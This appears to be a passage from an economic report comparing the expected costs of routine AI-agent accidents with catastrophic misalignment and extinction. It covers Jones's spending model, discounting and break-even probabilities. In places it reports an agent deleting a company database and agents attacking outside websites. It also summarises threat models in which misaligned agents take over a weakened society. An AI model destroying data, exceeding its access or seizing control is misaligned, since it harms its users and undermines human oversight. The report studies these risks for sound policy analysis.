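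The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, but "bounded" is a poor guide to cost, because the highest cost in the range is almost 400,000 times the lowest. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, below this report's $50 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

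Persistence affects cost because a payment system that fails for a month does far more damage than one that fails for an hour. However, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a severe disaster that ends quickly or a mild one that lasts for years. They also used a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which a $1 trillion loss would score 81 and a $550 trillion loss scores 100. Anyone calculating an expected loss therefore needs the dollar figures.

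Their taxonomy leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems, because the outcome is too uncertain. Carlsmith counts most such futures as existential catastrophes. The harm is hard to estimate because a world run by AI systems might have few deaths and high economic output. A measure based only on those would put the loss near zero, which few people would accept.

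### What past disasters cost

Trout and colleagues give US losses of about $150 billion for the September 2001 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19, in 2026 dollars. These figures differ by a factor of more than 100 and measure somewhat different things.

Of the $150 billion, $14 billion is for loss of life and $42 billion is for destroyed property. Most of the rest is lost economic activity, which Trout and colleagues attribute largely to fear, which changed how people travelled and spent. The figure for loss of life is low by current US standards. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per death, which would put the nearly 3,000 deaths at about $42 billion.

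More than half of the COVID-19 figure is the cost of death and illness. Comparing it directly with an estimate that covers only lost output would make the pandemic look worse partly because its figure counts more kinds of harm. The figure also comes from a paper published in October 2020, when much of the pandemic was still to come, so it was partly a forecast.

### How $100 billion of damage could cost trillions

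Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in GDP over five years. This assumes the disaster sets off a wider slump, as insurers suddenly stop covering AI, companies halt their use of it, governments impose strict rules, and investors pull their money out.

Two studies of imaginary cyberattacks, from 2014 and 2015, are cited in support of the claim. *The Sybil Logic Bomb* (Ruffle, 2020) describes the 2014 study, in which hidden corruption affects database software that many large companies use. The corruption introduces small errors that are hard to spot and build up over months or years. Agents that make plausible but wrong changes could cause similar damage. The 2015 study is about an attack on the US power grid.

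A later scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London also reaches the trillions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*, researchers modelled an attack on a major payments system at three levels of severity. World output fell by $2.2 trillion over five years in the mildest case and by $16 trillion in the worst, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. An average that low means the worst case had at most about 9% of the weight, so a modest change in the weights would move the average by trillions. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) adds that insurance would cover little of the loss.

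These are all models of events that never happened. In a real case, the September 2001 attacks, the total cost was only about 2.7 times the direct loss of life and property. At that ratio, the total cost of a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage would be $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

Trout and colleagues have some reason to expect a higher ratio. Government intervention limited the damage after 2001, and the US economy now depends heavily on confidence in AI. They report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. But they also discuss the possibility that AI investment is a bubble. If the bubble would have burst anyway, the disaster would only have brought the slump forward, and an analyst should count only the additional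 loss. A multi-trillion-dollar total is therefore possible but seems worse than the typical case.

### Pricing everyone's death

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If each life is assumed to be worth $1 million, human extinction would cost $8,200 trillion. That is 8,200 times the cost of the $1 trillion catastrophe and about 70 years of the world's current output.

The result depends almost entirely on the value assigned to each person. The US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per person would give a total of $116 quadrillion, while Stix and colleagues' total of $550 trillion comes to only about $67,000 per person. The largest of these estimates for the same event is more than 200 times the smallest.

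Applying the value of a statistical life to everyone's death has a deeper problem, because that value is based on small risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death could not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, and might not accept any sum to die. Scaling up works for small risks because a large group shares the cost and nearly all of them survive. If everyone dies, nobody is left to receive compensation or spend the money on something else.

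Adding up individual deaths could also understate the loss. When one person dies, that person's family, language and unfinished work usually continue. Extinction would end all of these and prevent any later generations.

The measure is easier to defend for a small chance of extinction. A person who faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year has much the same reason to pay to reduce it whether the cause would be a car crash or a disaster that killed everyone. Multiplying $8.2 quadrillion by a small probability of extinction therefore gives a rough expected cost, even though no one could pay the full amount. When the risk reaches 1% or more, the sums are large enough to change what people can afford, and simple multiplication is no longer enough.

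### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of their income people should give up to reduce the risk. Jones starts with a US value of life of $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. Because people could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of annual income might be reasonable if it were effective.

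He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the ideal amount.

The full model assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens, and that a single danger of extinction arrives after ten years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. Safety spending reduces the risk, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and part of the risk can't be removed:

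**risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × e^(−k × spending)**

Here k sets how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk without spending is 1%, and half of it is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The $10 million value of life is about 180 times average US consumption of $56,000 a year. Jones discounts the future by about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. He also assumes that each dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as people consume less, and that halving someone's consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable.

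People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones shows that this happens when:

**share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk and a value of life of 180 years, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which implies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

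Solving the full model with the baseline values gives 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer is much higher mainly because effectiveness in the baseline works out at 0.275, not 0.01. In a $30 trillion economy, this would cost about $4.7 trillion a year and reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
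|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
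| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, because people need to spend less to remove most of the avoidable risk.

The answer falls to zero if the risk is small enough, as in Jones's example of a 0.1% risk with the other baseline values unchanged. Solving his equation puts the cutoff at about 0.24% over ten years, or roughly 1 in 4,200 a year. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe, about 1 in 960 a year, is close to Jones's baseline. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is far below the cutoff, so using it in the same model would give an answer of zero.

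Even then, a result of zero is an argument against a vast spending programme, but not much of one against modest spending. In the baseline, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy, removes only about 0.7% of the avoidable risk. The formula doesn't account for a cheap measure that works unusually well, such as a $50 million safeguard that halves the chance of a catastrophe, which could still be worth the money.

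Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages depend on the ranges, which nobody has the data to narrow much. Effectiveness is the weakest input because there is no record of how much a given amount of spending has reduced extinction risk. Jones says he can't give the exact right number, according to Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school. His model is good evidence that large spending could be worthwhile at a risk of around 1%, but not that 15.8% is the right amount.

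Besides misalignment, Jones's model also covers people who use AI to kill, for example by designing a virus. Someone estimating the case for preventing misalignment alone should enter only the risk from misalignment.

### People who have not been born

The estimated harm from extinction has so far included only people alive today. Jones cites the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who emphasise that extinction could prevent trillions of future lives. They hold the disputed view that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, so losing those future lives would be far worse than losing everyone alive today.

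Others reply that people who never exist can't lose anything, so extinction harms only those who die. The usual objection is that, on this view, nothing would be lost if everyone alive today happily chose not to have children and humanity ended that way, which many people find hard to accept. But those who do count future people have to guess how many there would be, and that guess can easily affect the result more than any other number in the calculation.

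Discounting reduces the weight of later benefits. Economists defend it partly because people prefer benefits sooner, and partly because another disaster could end humanity first. In that case, preventing this one would bring no lasting gain. They also expect later generations to be richer, so an extra dollar will benefit them less. This argument is weaker for lives than for money, since richer people usually pay more to avoid death.

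Critics mostly accept an allowance for other disasters but object to valuing lives less merely because they come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 370 deaths in 200 years. Defenders of discounting answer that a rate of zero is troubling too, because if the future is long enough, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now.

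To see how much the rate matters, suppose that a new population of 8.2 billion replaces the old one every 80 years, and that each life is worth $1 million:

| Annual discount rate | Loss from extinction, including future people |
|---|---|
| 3% | $9.1 quadrillion |
| 1% | $14.9 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | $107 quadrillion |
| 0%, if humanity would otherwise last a million years | About $100,000 quadrillion |

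With a 3% discount rate, future people add only about a tenth to the $8.2 quadrillion loss for the present population, but with no discounting they account for almost all of the total loss.

The effect on Jones's spending figure is smaller, because people can't spend more than they have. When he counts one future population the size of today's, the optimal spending level rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Solving his equation with ten such populations gives about 49%, and with a hundred about 68%. Discounting has even less effect when only present people count, because the danger is just ten years away. Raising the discount rate from about 1% to 3% a year lowers the baseline figure from 15.8% to about 14%.

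Jones argues that the case for spending doesn't depend on future generations, and he notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion. With a 1% risk, he is right, because counting future generations changes only how much to spend. With a 0.1% risk, the best amount in the model is zero if only present people count, but a few percent of GDP if one future population counts too.

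### Extinction in the running example

The running example keeps the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion and lists extinction separately at $8.2 quadrillion, a figure that assigns no value to future people. Suppose that 1 in 100 catastrophes costing at least $1 trillion would go on to kill everyone, a share invented for this example. Carlsmith's last two steps imply that 38% would become existential catastrophes, though not all of those would involve extinction.

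| Annual chance of a catastrophe | Expected annual loss at $1 trillion | Expected annual loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $820 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 300 | $3.3 billion | $273 billion |

In every row, extinction adds 82 times as much as the $1 trillion loss does. The two amounts would be equal if only 1 in 8,200 catastrophes ended in extinction. No existing evidence can show whether the true share is closer to 1 in 8,200 or to 1 in 100.

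## Comparing the two totals

In the running example, with a tail index of 1.1 for both agents and people, accidents cost $11 billion a year gross and $2.2 billion net. The expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe is $10 million, $100 million or $3.3 billion a year, depending on which of the three illustrative probabilities is used.

The gross accident cost is larger than all three of those figures, but the net cost is smaller than the highest. Since nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst can instead ask how high it would have to be for the two risks to match. This is the break-even probability:

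**break-even probability = annual accident cost ÷ loss from one catastrophe**

| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even with $11 billion gross | Break-even with $2.2 billion net |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.1% a year (1 in 91) | 0.22% a year (1 in 455) |
| $20 trillion, the estimated US cost of COVID-19 | 0.055% (1 in 1,800) | 0.011% (1 in 9,100) |
| $8.2 quadrillion, for human extinction | About 1.3 in a million | About 0.27 in a million |

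Each break-even figure is for a catastrophe of the size in its row. Carlsmith's estimate for more than $1 trillion of damage, about 1 in 340 a year, lies between the two break-even figures in the top row. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is 37 times the gross figure in the bottom row, although it also includes extinction caused by people using AI to kill.

If 1 in 100 catastrophes killed everyone and the rest cost $1 trillion each, the average loss would be about $83 trillion. The break-even probability would then be 1 in 7,500 a year gross and 1 in 38,000 net.

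The gross figure is useful for choosing between safeguards, and the net figure for judging whether agents have increased an economy's losses. The net figure can be negative. If the tail index were 2 for agents' losses and 1.1 for people's, agents would save $6.8 billion a year, and a 0.68% annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would cancel that saving.

### Which input moves the answer most

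Starting from the gross break-even of 1.1%, the table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the catastrophe | $50 billion to $8.2 quadrillion | 22% to 1.3 in a million |
| Tail index of accidents | 2 to 1.1 | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Human accidents subtracted | None to 800,000 | 1.1% to 0.22% |
| Agents' accidents a year | 500,000 to 1.8 million | 0.55% to 2% |

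The assumed size of the catastrophe changes the result by a factor of 164,000, while each of the other inputs changes it by a factor of 3.6 to 5.5. Even if the loss is assumed to be between $1 trillion and $20 trillion, the result varies by a factor of 20. A better count of accidents would therefore do little to settle the comparison if people disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

Two of the smaller inputs can still greatly change the result. If people would have caused 1 million accidents instead of 800,000, the net break-even probability is zero. If the tail index is 1 or less, the accident total is infinite, and there is no break-even probability until the analyst sets a maximum loss.

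### Why a break-even figure is easier to defend

The $11 billion total for accidents is 110 times the $100 million total for misalignment, but that ratio depends on the invented 1-in-10,000 probability. An analyst can instead report the break-even probability, at which the two totals are equal, so that readers only have to decide whether the actual probability is higher or lower.

People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on which total is larger. Suppose one official puts the annual chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, both estimates are well below the break-even probability of 1.1%, so both officials should accept that accidents have the higher gross expected cost. For a $20 trillion catastrophe, the break-even is 1 in 1,800, which lies between their estimates, so they should reach different conclusions about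 which total is larger.

The break-even probability is still uncertain, and a single figure doesn't show the assumed size of the catastrophe. Suppose the average accident costs between $2,000 and $11,000, agents cause between 500,000 and 1.8 million accidents a year, and a catastrophe costs between $1 trillion and $20 trillion. Combining the lowest accident figures with the largest catastrophe gives a break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. The opposite combination gives about 1 in 50.

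That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the analyst can combine the ranges using the ratio of top to bottom in each. The logarithm of the combined ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the three ratios. Ratios of 5.5, 3.6 and 20 then combine into a ratio of about 40, compared with 396 if they are multiplied together. The break-even runs from about 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 160, with a midpoint near 1 in 1,000.

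A comparison of expected losses should then use the average of the possible values, not the middle one. If the example's three annual probabilities are equally likely, their average is about 0.115%, or 1 in 870, and 97% of that comes from the 1-in-300 case. With a loss of $1 trillion, the average probability gives an expected loss of $1.15 billion a year, while the middle probability gives $100 million.

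When the size of the catastrophe is uncertain, the break-even probability also depends on the average loss. If losses of $1 trillion and $20 trillion are equally likely, the average is $10.5 trillion and the gross break-even probability is about 0.1%. Averaging the break-even probabilities for the two losses instead gives 0.58%, more than five times too high.

Multiplying an average probability by an average loss also understates the expected loss if the two rise together. Suppose there is an even chance that agents are very dangerous (a 1-in-300 annual chance of losing $20 trillion) or slightly dangerous (a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion). The expected loss is $33 billion a year, but multiplying the averages gives $17.6 billion.

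### What must be true for a safeguard to pay

In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. They ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This is the same approach as a break-even probability, applied to a safeguard:

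**required annual probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)**

For an invented safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and only reduces the chance of a catastrophe, the required probabilities are:

| Share of the risk removed | $1 trillion loss | $20 trillion loss | $8.2 quadrillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 820,000 |
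| 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4.1 million |

At Carlsmith's probability of 1 in 340, the safeguard is worth buying against a $1 trillion loss only if it removes at least 34% of the risk. Opponents of the purchase can therefore say whether they dispute the probability, the loss or the claimed effect. The claimed effect is often the hardest to defend, because nobody has seen a safeguard prevent a catastrophe.

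The same test is easier to apply to accidents, because a firm could measure the reduction in its own losses within a year or two. To break even, a $1 billion safeguard would have to prevent about 9% of the $11 billion in accident losses, or half of them if the true total is $2 billion.

### Rare accidents that count twice

The $11 billion already includes rare disasters. About $2.8 billion of it comes from errors that each cost more than $1 billion, and the same curve implies a 1-in-8,000 annual chance of an error costing more than $1 trillion.

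An analyst double counts by adding a catastrophe estimate that includes events already covered by the accident curve. Suppose forecasters put the annual chance that AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage at 1 in 4,000. Unless the question excluded errors, their estimate includes them. If the accident curve is right, errors account for 1 in 8,000, which leaves 1 in 8,000 for misalignment and misuse together. Comparing the full 1 in 4,000 with the break-even probability would therefore overstate the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by at least a factor of two.

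Dividing losses by size instead of cause changes the question. If the analyst moves every error that costs more than $1 billion to the catastrophe total, the accident total is $8.2 billion, and the catastrophe total is $2.8 billion plus the expected loss from misalignment. The two totals are equal if a $1 trillion misalignment catastrophe has a 0.55% annual chance, half the original figure. Either division is legitimate, but an analyst who includes the large errors in both totals counts $2.8 billion twice.

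### Whether equal expected losses are equally bad

Two risks with the same expected loss count as equally bad in the break-even calculation, but their losses can vary by very different amounts from year to year. Carpenter and colleagues model total losses as a random number of events, each with a random cost. In the comparison's opening example, where both risks have an expected loss of $100 million a year, this model gives a standard deviation of $100,000 for the million independent $100 accidents and $10 billion for the 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion.

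Most people are risk averse, which means that they would give up some money on average to avoid a chance of losing a great deal. This follows if each dollar becomes more valuable to people as they have less. Under Jones's assumption that halving consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, the analyst should multiply a loss by:

**1 ÷ (1 − share of income lost)**

Suppose a catastrophe hits a $30 trillion economy and everyone shares the loss in proportion to income within one year. A $1 trillion loss is a thirtieth of income and counts as $1.03 trillion, which lowers the gross break-even only slightly, from 1.1% to 1.06%. A $20 trillion loss is two thirds of income and counts as $60 trillion, which lowers the break-even from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 5,500.

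The result therefore depends on who bears the loss. If the $1 trillion fell entirely on a tenth of the population, who together earn $3 trillion, it would take a third of their income and count as $1.5 trillion. Accidents need the same adjustment, since a wrong payment that would barely affect a bank could ruin a small shop.

Irreversibility is a separate reason to treat a catastrophe differently. Suppose a government could save $1 billion a year for 30 years by letting agents run its power grid, with a 1% chance that they would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected gain from going ahead now is $30 billion − $10 billion, or $20 billion. If five years of research would show for certain whether the agents are dangerous, waiting would have a higher expected gain. The government would give up $5 billion in savings but keep a 99% chance of the other $25 billion, which is worth $24.75 billion.

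Waiting is better here because the government can still adopt the agents later but could not undo the catastrophe. Expected values can account for this irreversibility, as they do in the example, if the analyst includes waiting among the options. Waiting has no such advantage if nobody would learn anything in the meantime, and it does harm if agents would have prevented human accidents.

### The dismal theorem

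The economist Martin Weitzman described a case in which expected loss stops being useful. His "dismal theorem", which he proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), is that under certain conditions people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one extra unit of consumption in the future.

The theorem holds only if the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the chance of such extreme poverty shrinks too slowly to offset that growth. The possible loss must also have no cap.

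Jones's assumption about consumption shows how these conditions work together. Each time consumption falls to a tenth, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. If the chance of falling that far becomes only 10 times smaller at each step, a drop to between 1% and 10% of today's consumption adds ten times as much to the total as a drop to between 10% and 100%. A drop to between 0.1% and 1% adds ten times as much again, and so on, so the total is infinite. If the chance became 1,000 times smaller at each step, each range would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

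Weitzman thought the slow decline in probability would often arise from ignorance. Analysts must estimate how variable the future is from limited data, and their uncertainty about this variability makes extreme outcomes more likely in their forecasts, even if the underlying process has a thin tail. The data are even poorer for AI than for the climate. Carpenter and colleagues point out that climate researchers have physical models and agree on what to measure, such as temperature and sea level.

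William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many realistic cases don't meet. If extreme outcomes become rare fast enough, or the value of an extra dollar stays finite as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. Nordhaus also objected that the assumption about near-zero consumption implies people would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of ruin, which they plainly don't do.

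Nordhaus shows that the infinite result comes from assumptions an analyst can reject, so it can't justify unlimited spending on preventing catastrophic misalignment. But as Weitzman warned, capping the loss doesn't make the estimate much more reliable if the estimate depends mostly on the cap. In the running example, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $8.2 quadrillion lowers the break-even probability 8,200-fold.

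The expected losses from misalignment and from routine accidents can both be infinite, and there is then no way to tell which is larger. An infinite expected loss from misalignment therefore doesn't by itself favour spending on preventing it. To compare the two, an analyst would have to cap the possible damage in both estimates, and should use the same cap unless there is a reason why errors could do less damage than unintended goals.

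### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even a finite harm can dominate every choice if it is large enough. If extinction costs about $100,000 quadrillion, as it does when future people count fully and humanity would otherwise last a million years, the gross break-even probability is about 1 in 9 billion a year. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible would still have to rank it above a million accidents a year. The same argument would apply to any other extinction scenario, however far-fetched.

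One response is to ignore probabilities below a fixed level, such as 1 in a million a year. But the result depends on how people divide up the danger. A 1-in-2-million annual risk falls below the threshold, but it adds up to 1 in 25,000 over 80 years. A hundred separate dangers of that size add up to 1 in 20,000 a year, and the rule would ignore all of them.

Another response is to cap the harm assigned to any outcome. This prevents one danger from overriding everything else, but once a disaster is near the cap, making it much worse adds little to its assigned harm.

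A more practical objection is that no estimate of 1 in 9 billion is reliable. The reasoning behind it is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so the number mostly reflects how much the forecaster trusts the argument. A safeguard might also have a similarly tiny chance of causing the disaster it is supposed to prevent, and nobody could tell whether it was more likely to cause the disaster or prevent it.

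This worry has less force against the published estimates, whose annual equivalents run from 1 in 340 to 1 in 20,000. Early nuclear insurers planned for a risk within that range, one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. Critics can reasonably say that the AI estimates are wrong, but not that the probabilities are too small to act on. The worry becomes serious when someone rejects those estimates, puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, and still finds that the expected harm from extinction outweighs everything else.

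### Whether accidents can add up to a catastrophe

Adding the two totals also assumes that routine accidents don't affect the probability of a catastrophe. But Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how many smaller harms from AI, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents, might together lead to an existential catastrophe.

Bales argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms make one another worse, and that the combined result is large enough to be catastrophic. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales suggests that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Repairing damage takes money and staff that people could have used elsewhere. In Britain, for example, COVID-19 left hospitals with little spare capacity. Frequent disasters can also wear people down until they stop responding well.

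A society in that condition would also be easier for misaligned agents to overpower. It might fail to notice the danger or agree on a response, and it might already be letting AI systems make many of its decisions. Bales argues that agents could then attempt a takeover with less ability and a weaker tendency to seek power.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions erode society's resilience until a further shock causes collapse. Bales regards their accounts as complementary, since Kasirzadeh relies more on the general behaviour of complex systems and illustrates it with a speculative picture of the world in 2040.

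Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, focuses on losses short of catastrophe. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Jackson expects agents to make such accidents a normal part of life. He describes four futures with large benefits from AI but increasing losses. In the two worst, the losses exceed the benefits, although no event destroys humanity. He does not estimate how likely any of these futures is.

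At $11 billion a year, accidents would take 91 years to cost $1 trillion. If the annual cost doubled every year, as the number of incidents roughly did in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's index, the cumulative cost would pass $1 trillion in the seventh year. That would be a huge loss, but a $30 trillion economy could absorb it, and adding up the cost of each accident already accounts for it. The arguments of Bales and Kasirzadeh also require the harms to make one another worse.

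A collapse caused by errors alone would still belong in the accident total. If accidents weakened a society and misaligned agents then took advantage, the loss would count as catastrophic misalignment, made more likely by the accidents. Bales notes that attributing harm to several interacting causes can lead to double counting. A firm rule about which total each loss belongs in helps prevent this.

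Suppose that a million accidents a year raise the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, this adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, which is small next to the accidents' direct cost of $11 billion. With the $83 trillion average loss that allows for extinction, it adds $8.3 billion. Each accident would then add an average of $8,300 in expected catastrophic harm to its direct cost of $11,000.

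Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents might also lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but sets this possibility aside because he is studying how things could go badly. The little evidence from agents so far fits this more hopeful view. Replit separated its customers' test and live databases after its agent deleted a database, and California's governor asked for wider incident reporting after agents attacked outside websites. But two responses to well-publicised events don't show what would happen if accidents became too common to attract attention.

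Firms could test for accumulation by checking whether each accident takes longer to repair when there are more of them. Suppose engineers need six hours per accident in a week with 10 accidents, but 15 hours per accident in a week with 50. If the accidents are equally serious, the staff are probably running out of capacity. If repair times stay the same, simply adding up the harm from each accident is adequate at that scale.

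The timing of accidents would also help show whether they are independent. If they are, and they average 100 a week, most weeks should have between about 80 and 120. Much larger swings would suggest a shared cause or accidents that trigger other accidents. A shared cause, such as a faulty model update, would tend to hit many firms at once, while a chain of accidents would spread from each firm to its customers and suppliers over the following hours or days.

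Neither test would show that accidents make a misalignment catastrophe more likely. To look for evidence of that, a firm could plant harmless examples of misaligned behaviour in its agents' logs, such as a falsified record or an attempt to use a forbidden password, and compare the share its reviewers catch in weeks with few accidents and in weeks with many. If they caught 80% when accidents were few and 40% when there were many, routine accidents would be weakening one of the defences against misaligned agents, and the analyst would have a reason to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe as accidents increase.

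## The bias toward harms that can be counted

Suppose a government office puts the running example into a cost-benefit table and enters $11 billion a year for routine accidents. Nobody will vouch for a probability of catastrophic misalignment, so an official types "not quantified" in that row. The spreadsheet skips text when it adds up a column, so the total is $11 billion. Budget staff who see only the total will fund safeguards against accidents but not against misalignment, even though nobody decided that misalignment was harmless.

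The funding gap then tends to widen, because money for preventing accidents also pays for better accident records, which make next year's request easier to justify. Staff who worry about misalignment have no such records to support their own requests.

Whether people can count a harm depends largely on past efforts to measure it. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of liver damage caused by drugs. Doctors can count these cases because medicine spent more than a century developing shared terms, laboratory tests and reporting systems, but the drugs were damaging livers before those existed. A blank in a table, like a missing insurance price, may therefore mean only that nobody has found a way to fill it.

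### Accidents that nobody sees

The same bias distorts comparisons among routine accidents. Suppose a firm's agents delete 100 folders a year at a cost of $10,000 each, and staff notice every deletion. The agents also put 5,000 wrong figures into reports at a cost of $1,000 each, but staff trace only 2% of those losses to an agent. The firm records $1 million in losses from deletions and $100,000 from wrong figures, although the wrong figures cost $5 million. A manager who relied on these records would buy better backups and do nothing about the wrong figures.

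Correcting for the bias therefore doesn't always favour spending on catastrophe. It can also raise the accident total.

### The Lucretius problem

People often assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen. Nassim Taleb named this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that a river looks enormous to anyone who has never seen a bigger one.

The assumption fails because, if accidents are independent and the distribution of their severity stays the same, each one is equally likely to be the largest. If the number of accidents is the same each year, the fourth year has a 1-in-4 chance of bringing a new record. If the number doubles every year, the fourth year has 8 of every 15 accidents in the four years, so the chance is 53%.

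The new record may also be far larger than the old one. With a tail index of 1.1, a loss that breaks the record has a 47% chance of being more than twice the old record and an 8% chance of being more than ten times as large. Carpenter and colleagues add that losses may get worse over time, in which case these figures would be too low.

### Spotting the bias in an estimate

A reader can start by looking for harms that a table lists as "unknown" or "not assessed". If deleting one of those rows doesn't change the total, the analyst has counted that harm as zero.

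The upper limit of a loss range can also be too low. An analyst might report that accidents cost between $1,000 and $10 million because $10 million is the largest loss on file. In the running example with a tail index of 1.1, ignoring accidents above $10 million would leave out about $4.4 billion of the $11 billion total.

The period covered by the data may also be too short to include any rare events. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a record must be about three times as long as the average gap between events. That means 12 years for accidents above $1 billion, which happen about once every four years in the example, and 900 years for a catastrophe with a 1-in-300 annual chance.

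The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how a short safety record can mislead. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recounts that NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown 24 times before then without such a disaster. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of that record, so it was hardly evidence against their estimate. In total, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

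### The charge that catastrophe is a distraction

Some critics see the opposite bias, arguing that speculative catastrophes draw attention away from people AI is harming now, for instance through biased decisions, lost jobs or fake sexual images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace this worry back to at least a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. They also cite Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023.

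A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which Price quotes at length, took the same side. It called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. An opinion article in the science magazine Undark suggests that the people who build AI have another motive, because warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with the harm AI already does.

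Price, a philosopher, replies that people can care about both. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. He thinks setting the risk aside requires much stronger evidence than examining it does.

This is a good answer to people who want the subject dropped. But a government with a fixed budget can't work out from it how much to spend on each harm, and Price accepts that limited time and money force choices. The argument about motives is even less conclusive, because developers may profit both from exaggerating what their systems can do and from denying that those systems are dangerous.

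### AI as a normal technology

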